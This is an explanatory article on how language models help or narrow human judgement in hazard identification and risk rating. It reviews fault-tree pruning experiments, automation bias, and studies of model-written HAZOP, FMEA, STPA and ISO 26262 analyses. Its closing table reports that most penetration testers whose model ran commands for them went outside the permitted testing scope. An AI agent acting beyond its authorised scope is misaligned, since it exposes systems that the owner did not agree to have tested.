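# Using language models in hazard identification and risk analysis without narrowing human judgement

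## What hazard identification is and how it can be narrowed

Hazard identification is the step in a safety analysis that lists what could go wrong with a system, before anyone rates the dangers or acts on them. Engineers do this for chemical plants, aircraft, medical devices and household appliances, usually with one of a few established methods. The analyst responsible for the list has traditionally worked from drawings, accident records and the memory of colleagues. Analysts now also ask large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to suggest entries.

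A model may bring up a hazard that the analyst would have missed, but its list may also limit where the analyst looks. The analyst might spend an afternoon checking and rewording thirty suggestions and never consider a hazard missing from the list. Psychologists produced this effect in the 1970s with a printed diagram of reasons a car might not start.

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. Its risk combines the severity and likelihood of that harm. Many organisations work out risk by multiplying a score for each or by looking up the two scores in a grid. The example throughout is a domestic gas water heater with an electronic controller. A burner heats water in a steel tank. A sensor sends the temperature to the controller, which opens the gas valve and fires the igniter when the water cools below a set point, then closes the valve when the water is hot enough. A flue carries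 the burnt gas outdoors, and a relief valve on the tank opens if the temperature or pressure gets too high.

Even this small system has quite different kinds of hazards. Hot water can scald people, and the tank can burst. A checklist for building managers, Buildings' *3 steps to water heater safety*, covers burnt gas spilling into the room, the smell of leaking fuel, and water leaks that may point to a damaged tank or excess pressure. Scalds are far more common than burst tanks and usually do far less damage, so the two could end up with similar risk ratings, but only if someone has written both down first.

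### Four methods, one water heater

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides a process into parts, states what each part should do, and then applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to each one. In a gas water heater, for example, "less" air reaching the burner leads to incomplete combustion and carbon monoxide. If the gas supply drops to "none", the water runs cold, and unburnt gas may enter the room if the supply returns when there is no flame. By using the guide words, the team can find deviations they did not have in mind, but only for the parts and quantities they wrote down at the start.

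Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts. The analyst fills in a table of how each component can fail and what happens as a result. If the temperature sensor reads too low, the controller keeps the burner on and the tank overheats. The relief valve, which has its own row, can stick shut with no visible effect until something else overheats the tank. An analyst who considers one failure at a time can easily miss harm that requires two failures.

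System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst maps who or what controls the process, then asks when each command would be unsafe if it were given, withheld, mistimed, or kept up for too long. In a gas water heater, for example, opening the gas valve is unsafe if the igniter has not fired. Keeping the valve open after the water is hot is also unsafe, so the analyst looks for ways that could happen, such as the software using an old temperature reading as if it were current. No component has broken in that case, so a table of component failures might not include it.

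A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event to its possible causes. According to the University of Idaho's *Fault trees*, the method came from Bell Laboratories, and the American reactor safety study of 1975 largely formalised it. If the top event is "the tank bursts", the analyst uses an AND gate to join two conditions that must occur together: the pressure exceeds what the tank can bear, and the relief valve does not release it. Any one of several causes is enough to produce the second condition, so the analyst puts an OR gate below it. The National Research Council Canada's *OS3 Safety in Use*, which explains the purpose of a plumbing rule, lists three: there is no relief valve, it opens at too high a pressure, or it is in the wrong place.

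The gates also determine how probabilities combine. For independent causes, an AND gate multiplies them. If excess pressure occurs in one year out of a hundred and the relief valve fails on one occasion in a thousand (both figures invented), the tank bursts about once in 100,000 years. An OR gate with independent inputs of probability *a* and *b* gives 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is close to *a* + *b* when both are small. Simple multiplication can be badly wrong when the causes are not independent. For example, mineral scale from hard water can both overheat the bottom of a tank and clog its relief valve, making bursts much more frequent than once in 100,000 years.

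These methods widen what people consider. In its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), NASA credits fault trees and other probabilistic methods with exposing weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had missed. But each method starts from something a person has already written down, whether a list of parts, a map of commands or a choice of top event, and whatever that person left out tends to stay out of the analysis.

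### What an omission costs

An omission is a real hazard that is absent from the list. In a sample hazard table from the National Academies Press, one row runs from corrosion in a steel tank through rust, unreduced operating pressure and rupture to injured people. The last column gives the remedy, which is to use stainless steel and put the tank at a suitable distance from people and equipment. If nobody had started that row, the table would not have included its remedy. A false entry takes a reviewer some time to check and strike out, but when a hazard is missing the reviewer has no entry to check.

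An analyst also cannot tell from the calculated probability that a cause is missing. Suppose the analyst's tree for the water heater contains two causes of overheating, each with a yearly probability of 0.004, for a total of about 0.008. The analyst has not thought of a third cause, with a yearly probability of 0.01, in which a technician opens the thermostat and alters it because the tenants want hotter water. The true total is then about 0.018, more than twice the calculated one, even though every step of the calculation is correct.

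Some omissions matter more than others. The relief valve protects the tank against excess pressure from any cause, so it still works if the analyst forgot one cause of overheating. Because the valve does nothing about carbon monoxide, leaving out burnt gas altogether is much worse than leaving out one more way to overheat the tank, even though both would count the same in a tally of missing entries.

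Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, doubts that an experienced reviewer could find the gap. He expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding errors that leave a cue, such as a gate of the wrong type in a fault tree, but a missing input to an OR gate is harder to find. He suggests that an expert who declares a tree complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees for similar systems in the past. This works for kinds of gap the expert has met before, but less well when an engineer who knows a great deal about mechanical thermostats reviews a heater run by software. Strigini also points out that people become experts by seeing many problems together with their correct solutions, and for omissions the correct solution may turn up only after an accident.

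*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives examples of major hazards that experienced people overlooked. Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the electrical cables for the separate safety systems ran close together. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, until the average yearly loss was higher than before. These omissions involved connections between parts, or between the system and the people around it, which a parts list would not have revealed.

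### The car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the same three psychologists, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, had already tested directly whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete. They used a fault tree for a familiar event, a car failing to start. The full tree had six main branches, for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Most of these listed detailed causes, such as lights left on or a cracked distributor cap. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

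One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw pruned versions, each missing three of the six branches with no indication that anything had been removed. All the students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches they were shown. The instructions warned that the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and gave this as the reason for the "other" branch.

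Removing a branch from a diagram does not change how often cars fail from the causes on that branch. Students who saw a pruned tree should therefore have assigned to "other" the combined share that the full-tree group assigned to "other" and the three missing branches. In one version, the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing. The full-tree group had assigned 39.0% of failures to those three and 7.8% to "other", so students who saw this version should have assigned 46.8% to "other", but they assigned 14.0%. In the other version, the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing, and students assigned 22.7% to "other" when they should have assigned 61.1%.

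The rest went to the branches that were still visible. When three branches were removed, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%. The last column of the table shows what people would have answered if the missing causes had not existed, calculated by deleting those three branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the remainder up to 100.

| Who, and what was missing | Due to "other" | Given to "other" | Expected if the missing causes did not exist |
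|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| 26 students; battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 16.7% |
| 16 mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 9.7% |

The first group of students landed almost exactly on total neglect.

The mechanics in the last row had about 15 years of experience on average, and their results come from a repeat of the experiment. Thirteen other mechanics saw the full tree and supplied the baseline. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. The mechanics gave "other" only about half the share it should have received, while students with the same pruned tree gave it less than a third. With groups of 13 and 16, that difference is suggestive at best.

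A second study showed the same pattern, but people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This is more worrying for risk analysis, because an omission may lower the apparent risk of the whole system as well as inflating the share of the causes that remain. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made its subject seem more important.

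The experiment has limits as evidence about hazard lists. Participants divided up percentages without having to come up with causes, and their answers were compared with other participants' beliefs rather than with repair records. But the experiment does measure how complete a list appears to a reader, and an analyst with a finished list from a model has to make the same judgement. The analyst may well have less help than the students did, since a hazard table does not usually end with a row for everything else.

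Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate "all other problems" in a fault tree. The first was availability. People judge something to be common when examples come to mind easily, and "all other problems" brings few to mind. The second was ambiguity. A corroded cable might count as a battery problem or a starting problem, so a person who sees only one of those branches may reasonably put it there. The third was credibility, the assumption that whoever drew the tree would not have left out anything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow had people generate causes and sort causes into categories in separate parts of the experiment, and varied how believable the story behind the tree was. Availability was the broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the categories overlapped. Credibility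 explained none of the underestimate, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

That last result bears on whether to warn analysts that a source is unreliable. A warning might help if people overlooked the missing branches because they trusted the designer, but it would not help them recall causes that do not come to mind. The result may not carry over to language models, because people may trust a model's fluent text differently from a printed diagram in 1994.

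In a later account, *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) put less weight on memory. They propose that people first give every listed possibility an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little towards what they believe. This fits the effect of splitting a branch, since the two new branches start with two shares instead of one. In their five studies, the bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Both mechanisms may well operate at once. With either mechanism, the listed entries influence an analyst's judgement more than they should.

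In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, Ofir (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully make up for the missing branches. This agrees with the more charitable reading of the mechanics. Ofir also had some people generate many reasons for failure and others only a few. Those who generated only a few gave more weight to "all other problems". Producing a long list felt difficult, and people seemed to take the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. In further experiments, this feeling of ease or effort mainly influenced people with less knowledge, while more knowledgeable people relied on what they had recalled.

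Given this finding, asking a junior analyst to think of ten more hazards could lengthen the list but also leave the analyst more convinced, wrongly, that it is complete. There are better ways to extend a pruned tree, and they are part of the search for hazards that nobody listed.

### Anchoring, fixation and automation bias

The pruning experiments concern how people read a list. Three other lines of research describe how a suggestion affects the answers people produce themselves.

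Anchoring means staying too close to a starting value or suggestion. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at. Participants then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The number influenced estimates even though participants could see it was arbitrary. In safety work, the clearest counterpart is a model's proposed severity or likelihood score, which looks more informative than a number from a wheel.

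Fixation is the tendency of people who have seen an example to generate ideas that resemble it. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith gave engineering designers a problem, some with a sample solution and some without. Those who saw the sample reproduced more of its features, including faulty ones. Asked to design a spill-proof coffee cup, some copied a straw or mouthpiece from the sample although the instructions had ruled out both. Similarly, an analyst who reads "temperature sensor reads low" at the top of a model's list may then write down five more sensor faults and nothing about the flue.

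Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of the participants a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. People with it missed events that the aid had not flagged (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

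In hazard identification, an analyst makes an error of omission by leaving out carbon monoxide when the model does, despite knowing that gas burners produce it. The analyst makes an error of commission by copying into the table the model's incorrect claim that the relief valve guards against gas leaks. Over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output beyond what its quality warrants, covers both errors.

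No one in these experiments was asked to list hazards, so they give reasons to expect narrowing, but we can't estimate its size from them. The flight study is the closest, because its participants were looking for problems with a machine's help. But the events they were looking for appeared in plain view on instruments, while a hazard analyst has to think of the events first. Brainstorming experiments with language models are closer to that part of the work, though less related to safety.

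### Three forms of narrowing

Narrowing means that analysts consider a smaller range of possibilities. It can occur within one analyst's list, across different analysts' lists, or in work an analyst later does without the model. Each of the three needs its own measurement, and a good result on one doesn't rule out a bad result on another.

The natural measure of a single list is coverage, the share of the system's real hazards that the list contains. Coverage can't be calculated directly, because nobody has the full set of real hazards. *How Many Alternatives?* treats this as a general problem of prediction and diagnosis, because the standard tools of probability assume a complete list of possibilities, and in many practical situations no such list exists. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as the merged findings of several expert teams or the record of past accidents. It also helps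 to measure diversity by counting the kinds of hazard in the list. For the water heater, those might be component faults, software, fuel and burnt gas, installation, maintenance, and the behaviour of residents. A list of thirty hazards is still narrow if they all concern sensors and valves. The results of analysts who used a model should be compared with those of similar analysts who had the same time and no model.

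The quantity to measure across analysts is the overlap between their hazard lists. One simple measure is the number of hazards two lists share divided by the number of distinct hazards in both lists combined. Two lists of 12 with 4 in common score 4/20, or 0.2; two lists of 18 with 16 in common score 16/20, or 0.8. Overlap matters because organisations rely on the second person to see what the first missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heater has 40 real hazards and five analysts study it separately. Without a model, each finds 12 and together they find 30. With the same model, each finds 18 and together they find 22. Each analyst's coverage rises from 30% to 45% while the group's falls from 75% to 55%, so a study that scored only individual lists would report an improvement and miss the group's decline.

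The effect on later work takes longest to observe. An analyst who has used a model for six months may have had less practice at starting from a blank page, or may have come to think in the model's categories. But the analyst may also have learned from the model's lists about kinds of hazard that no colleague ever mentioned. To find out, researchers would randomly assign analysts to work with or without a model for some time, then have all of them analyse a new system without a model, and compare the coverage and diversity of their results with those from a test taken beforehand. The new system has to differ from the earlier ones, because a good score on a second gas water heater might only mean that the analyst remembers the model's list for the first.

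## What a model's own hazard list contains and lacks

The most direct evidence about which parts of an analysis to give a model comes from tests in which a model does the analysis alone and specialists grade the result. In most of these tests, the model wrote a long, plausible list of hazards with some serious gaps, and many of the entries would have fitted almost any similar system. Its ratings of the hazards were usually worse than the list. Most of the evidence that models list hazards well comes from models that newer ones have replaced, while the evidence that they rate hazards poorly includes models from 2026.

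### Long lists with gaps

For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 how six consumer products, including fire extinguishers, window blinds, hammers and bath toys, could fail or injure someone. They then had it turn its answers into an FMEA table with numerical scores, suggest remedies, and write guidance for designers, users and regulators. Thirteen product safety professionals graded the output in 24 assessments, which covered every product except bath toys.

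In 19 of the 24 assessments, the professional rated the failure list's completeness as good or better, and many were surprised by how much it covered. But one pointed out that the fire extinguisher list omitted the pressure vessel, which is the body of the extinguisher and so critical that outside inspectors check it regularly.

The completeness ratings may be too high, because the professionals could have missed gaps in a finished list, just as the students and mechanics missed gaps in the pruned car diagram.

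Collier and colleagues also gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. The lists overlapped, but each included some useful suggestions missing from the others, along with some invalid ones. Using a second model might therefore be a simple way to improve coverage, although merging the lists by hand took a lot of work.

The most favourable result comes from the construction industry. *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?* (Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 16 experts from Finnish construction companies. In spring 2023, the model and the experts worked on the same case, the renovation of a 1930s health centre in Helsinki that would stay partly open during the work. Reviewers from the industry scored the anonymous answers out of 10 without knowing that one came from a model. GPT-4 averaged 8.6 and the experts 5.7,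 and no single expert matched the model. On identifying risks alone, the scores were 8.2 and 6.1.

These were risks to a project, including its budget and schedule, so only some were hazards in the safety sense. Some of the experts wrote very short answers, and Nyqvist and colleagues acknowledge that limited time and motivation may have affected the responses. The model was therefore compared with what busy people write for a research study, which may be much worse than what they would produce for a real project.

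A long list can also contain many invalid entries. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini wrote HAZOP worksheets from the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's pipes, vessels and controls. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate, a worksheet of that length would contain about 13 valid scenarios and 21 that someone would have to strike out.

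The gap between the two measures is understandable, because a similarity score mostly measures how closely a worksheet reads like a HAZOP. "High pressure opens the relief valve" and "high pressure fails to open the relief valve" share nearly all their words, but only the second describes a dangerous failure.

### Models working through STPA

Results for STPA vary more, partly because the studies gave the model very different tasks. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) tested ChatGPT in January 2023 on a water tank with an electric heating element, a thermometer and a controller. Diemert and Weber combined each of the controller's commands with STPA's standard phrases to produce 78 yes-or-no questions. One was whether sending the heater its "enable" signal too early could push the outgoing water above 90°C. They then classified every word of the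 answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

Some useful content appeared in 64% of the answers. The share of incorrect words was 11% for the simplest tank, 17% for a moderately complex one, and 36% for the most complex one. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the inflow valve did not affect the temperature of the outgoing water, although cold water entering a tank cools the water already inside.

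This experiment mainly tested whether ChatGPT could check a possible hazard that someone else had thought of. In trial runs, ChatGPT also suggested other dangers, such as water freezing in the tank. Diemert and Weber stopped this by adding "There are no more dangerous events" to the system description. That made the answers easier to score, but it removed the behaviour an analyst looking for omissions would most want.

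Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, looked at open-ended listing. They had ChatGPT search for unsafe control actions, STPA's term for the dangerous uses of a command. One system was a car's automatic emergency brake, and the other adjusts customers' electricity use to the available supply. Human experts had already published STPA results for both, which served as the baseline. The researchers compared three ways of working:

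- With a single request for a whole STPA, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some in the baseline.
- When experts prompted it through the steps one at a time without examining its answers, it found everything in the baseline and more.
- When experts studied each answer and used it to frame the next question, the combined result was the most complete, but this took the most time and skill.

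The last arrangement tests people working with a model. The step-by-step arrangement gives better evidence of what the model can do alone, but its result is impressive only if the baseline was thorough. The published analysis listed only four unsafe control actions for the command to apply the brakes.

John Thomas of MIT got much worse results when he uploaded the official STPA handbook to ChatGPT and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite (*Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, 2024). ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a malfunction in the thermal control system, but a hazard in STPA is a dangerous state of the whole system, such as a satellite entering an orbit from which it cannot recover. After 22 prompts and about two hours of corrections, Thomas had two acceptable hazards. He estimates that a person who had spent half an hour learning the method could do the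 same work in 10 to 20 minutes.

Thomas deliberately used simple prompts because other people were proposing to do the same, so a more skilled user might have got better results. He also used a strict definition of a hazard. Under a broader definition, a failed thermal control system is a hazard, and ChatGPT's first list would have received much more credit. That list would still be of little use to a team that needs a proper STPA, because it is in the wrong form. Thomas worried most that people without training in STPA would find the wrong answers convincing.

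Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found that models did not follow a method well. They had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone on STPA and on the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. ChatGPT generally gave more comprehensive answers, but neither model applied systems thinking or built properly on its earlier answers. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, were more hopeful after trying both chatbots on examples from healthcare and aviation. People steered the models interactively in that study, which may explain much of the difference.

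### Are models better at listing than at rating?

In the consumer product study, professionals rated ChatGPT's severity scores as poor or fair in 13 of 24 assessments, its likelihood scores in 16 of 23, and its scores for how hard a failure is to detect in 15 of 23. One complained that nearly every hazard was scored as likely and hard to detect. Another noticed that the likelihood scores for window blinds varied from one strangulation hazard to the next for no clear reason.

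The Finnish construction study did not find this drop. GPT-4 scored 8.4 for analysing risks and 8.2 for identifying them, while analysis was the human experts' weakest area, at 5.3. But the task was to explain in writing which risks were critical, and a fluent explanation can earn a good mark even when the priorities are wrong. A bare score, such as 8 out of 10 for likelihood, is easier to challenge. Neither study checked the ratings against accident records.

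A much larger test points the same way as the consumer product study, and it used models from 2026. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from industrial car projects that followed ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers using the standard rate three things:

- severity, or how badly people could be hurt;
- exposure, or how often the driving situation arises;
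- controllability, or how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

A lookup table turns the three ratings into a risk class from A to D, with the strictest safety requirements for D. Cases below A are classed as QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough.

Every case in SAFARI concerns the same malfunction, a car producing unrequested drive force, but the roads, weather, speeds and surrounding traffic vary. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They gave each model three worked examples and ran the task both with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning first.

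The main measure was macro-F1. For each risk class, let *P* be the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct, and *R* the share of cases truly in that class that the model assigns to it. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A perfect model scores 1. GPT-5.5 had the best result for the risk class, 0.261.

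The top score for plain accuracy is higher, at 53.3%, but this measure is misleading because so many of the cases are QM. A model can score fairly well by choosing QM too often, which is also the dangerous mistake because it removes the special safety requirements. The models wrongly put 14.9% of the class A, B and C cases into QM when they answered without written reasoning, and 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning first.

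Wu and colleagues also wrote a few fixed rules for comparison, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. They tested nine models with two ways of prompting, which gave 18 sets of model results. The rules beat 12 of these on severity and 13 on controllability, but only 5 on the final risk class and none on exposure.

There is good evidence that models rate hazards badly, but SAFARI gives much weaker support to the claim that they list hazards well. Wu and colleagues describe the models as good at producing plausible hazard descriptions, and all nine scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk when they answered without written reasoning. But no model scored above 0.200, on a scale from 0 to 1, for matching the expert's account of how the malfunction leads to harm in that situation.

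SAFARI also supplied the malfunction in every case, so it doesn't measure what share of a car's hazards GPT-5.5 would list on its own. The results that show models doing well at listing hazards come from 2023, and current models may do better, but that wouldn't mean their ratings have improved as much.

### Generic and site-specific hazards

Graders in several studies complained that the models' entries were too general. One professional remarked that the hammer guidance would make as much sense for "steak, car or airplane". In Helsinki, several reviewers praised the breadth of GPT-4's answer but thought much of it applied to any building project. The harshest reviewer said it overlooked the safety of people outside the site. Another found it broad but sufficiently focused on the project. The human experts' answers were thinner, but reviewers often found them more practical and closer to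 the actual job.

A model can miss a local hazard because its input lacked the relevant fact, or because it did not use a fact it was given. Suppose tenants keep turning up the thermostat on their water heater. A model given only the heater's manual has no information about this, although it might list tampering as a general possibility. The analyst can supply the missing information by describing the building and its residents. More description won't help much if the model fails to use relevant facts already in its input.

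SAFARI suggests that models from 2026 still ignore relevant facts. Wu and colleagues examined the errors by hand and found that models often left out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. In one example, the expert described a car surging forward on a downhill road and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that a car accelerated on a straight road and hit the vehicle in front. The distance matters because it determines how long the driver has to react. The missing slope is less clearly an error, since the scenario printed with the example does not mention one.

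Details like these also affect the ratings. In another example, someone was crossing the road 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision, but the model gave the worst controllability rating. That one error moved the case from class B to class D.

Models may also miss hazards that arise from a combination of conditions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sensor readings from 60 scenarios. The models were almost perfect at spotting a single reading above its safety limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was still below its own limit. Iqbal decided which combinations deserved a warning, and other experts might choose differently. Still,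 many serious accidents arise from combined conditions, such as a tank overheating while scale is clogging its relief valve.

It is less clear whether models get worse as systems become more complicated. Diemert and Weber found a steep rise in incorrect content, but Qi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between simple and complex control diagrams. Their simplest group contained only five commands, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

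A model's knowledge of a technical field does not show that it can identify local hazards. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse how operators might fail during a steam generator tube rupture, a type of nuclear plant accident. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis, which showed substantial knowledge of the field. But Claude had also written the accident scenarios, so it never had to handle unfamiliar details from a real plant.

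For now, it makes sense to use a model to draft a list of the common hazards for a type of system. The analyst's own time is better spent on the particular installation, combinations of failures, and the ratings.

### Scoring without a complete list

Without a full set of real hazards to grade against, researchers used the substitutes in this table.

| Study | Models | Standard for grading |
|---|---|---|
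| Diemert and Weber | ChatGPT, January 2023 | The two researchers' own judgement of each word |
| Qi and colleagues | ChatGPT, 2023 | Published human analyses and expert judgement |
| Collier and colleagues | Mainly ChatGPT 3.5 | Ratings by 13 product safety professionals |
| Nyqvist and colleagues | GPT-4 | Blind scores from construction experts |
| Thomas | ChatGPT, 2024 | The STPA handbook and earlier human analyses |
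| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Gemini | A worksheet prepared by experts |
| Wu and colleagues | Nine models, including GPT-5.5 | Engineers' records, with another model judging the text |

Most researchers either ask experts to review the model's list or compare it with a list that experts made. Two papers for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026 each use one of these methods. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had experts review a model's HAZOP of a portable water production system for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared models' hazard analyses with the work of experienced engineers. Reviewers can easily overlook what is missing from a list, while researchers who make comparisons treat the experts' list as if it were complete.

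An invented example shows how much the second problem can matter. Experts list 20 hazards for a water heater and a model lists 30, of which 12 match. If the other 18 count as errors, only 40% of the model's list is correct. But if someone investigates those 18 and finds that 6 are real hazards the experts missed, 60% is correct. The model's list then has 18 of the 26 known hazards, close to the experts' 20, and there may be others that neither list contains.

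Experts also disagree about what counts as a good answer. One Helsinki reviewer called GPT-4's answer the best of those they had read, while another thought its author was not fit to lead such projects. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that whether an unsafe control action is judged correct depends on the judge's background, and they had two independent teams check their results. In SAFARI, two engineers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest. That is far better than the models did, but the engineers were reviewing existing analyses and might have agreed less if each had written their own from scratch.

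Wu and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Max score the written hazard descriptions and compared its scores with engineers' ratings on 180 outputs. The correlations were strong, between about 0.81 and 0.95, but scores that were always one point below the engineers' ratings would still correlate perfectly with them. The very low scores for describing how harm occurs could therefore be partly due to the model scoring lower than engineers would.

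A model may do much worse on a new design than on a textbook system, because it may have read the textbook answers during training. Thomas noticed that parts of ChatGPT's satellite analysis seemed to be assembled from public STPA examples, including outdated and incorrect ones. Qi and colleagues used two baselines that were already in print. Diemert and Weber deliberately chose a system with common vocabulary, and warn that performance could fall on one with more specialised terms.

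SAFARI's cases came from company projects, so they are less likely to have been in the tested models' training data, but the dataset is now available for later models to train on. A company could reduce this risk by testing a model on one of its own unpublished analyses. It would give the model the original system description without the hazard list, then compare the model's list with the original.

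Researchers can also test models on hazards they have planted themselves. *Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Tsyganskiy, 2026) uses 12 ordinary requests, each with one hidden hazard that follows from the stated facts. A model gets full credit only if it raises the hazard without a hint, and two safe requests help catch models that warn about everything. This method doesn't need a complete list of hazards, but with only 12 items, a single answer changes the score by about 8 percentage points. And because a person thought of each planted hazard, the test can't show whether a model would find one that people had missed.

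## Whether people find more hazards with a model's help

Few researchers have compared people who look for hazards with a model's help with similar people who work without one. In these trials, people with a model usually report more hazards. It is less clear whether a team with a model looks in more places, and in a trial on reviewing software, the assisted reviewers seem to have looked in fewer.

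### Construction students with ChatGPT

The most direct test comes from construction, where designers can often remove a danger to building workers by changing the drawings. In *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024) ran a randomised experiment in which 162 civil and construction engineering students looked for hazards at the design stage, with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT identified about 40% more hazards.

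Because the students were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that ChatGPT raised the count. But very different behaviour could produce the same 40% increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical student finds 10 hazards alone and 14 with ChatGPT. The student with ChatGPT may have thought of the usual 10 and taken four more from the model. Or the student may have copied all 14 from the model, in which case the list would omit any hazard that the student would have noticed but ChatGPT missed.

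Comparing two averages can't distinguish these cases or show whether any student found a hazard that ChatGPT had not listed. To find out, researchers would need to score ChatGPT's list alone and record what each student added to it. They would also need to compare the students' lists, in case ChatGPT gave everyone much the same extra hazards.

Students also have little experience of construction sites, so they had a lot to gain. A site manager who already knows most of what ChatGPT would list might gain much less.

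Trials of this kind are hard to find for HAZOP, FMEA or threat modelling (listing the ways an attacker could misuse a system) as of late 2026. Most publications describe a tool and try it on a few cases. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews many of them. In one, by Xu, ChatGPT suggested failure modes for products such as electric scooters and car seats, including some that human analysts had missed. That is encouraging, but we still don't know what the analysts would have written with ChatGPT's help.

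*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) compares an AI-driven process for analysing car hazards with a conventional manual analysis. The AI-driven process found 20% more hazards on average, in up to 80% less time. But these are two different ways of organising the work, so the model's effect on what a person thinks of remains unknown. Researchers have also tested Farsight and Privy, two tools that help people who build AI products foresee harms and privacy risks, but those tests are more relevant to how people choose among a model's proposals.

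### Forty security testers on one network

The most informative trial comes from computer security. In a penetration test, an organisation authorises people to attack its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. This resembles hazard identification because nobody tells the testers what there is to find, and they produce a list of problems that vary in severity.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, paired them mainly by amount of experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair a model. Each tester had eight hours on a copy of the same network and knew only where to start and which parts they were allowed to test. The assisted testers used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and software tools, so the model did much of the testing as well as suggesting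 what to try.

Reviewers then split the testers' write-ups into separate findings. They accepted a finding only if the records showed that the tester had demonstrated it. Two experts rated the severity of each finding. They agreed on about 90% of them, and a third expert helped settle the rest.

| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean findings per tester | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Median findings per tester | 14 | 2 |
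| Mean High or Critical findings per tester | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Testers who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score, weighted by severity | 135 | 158 |
| Testers who went outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

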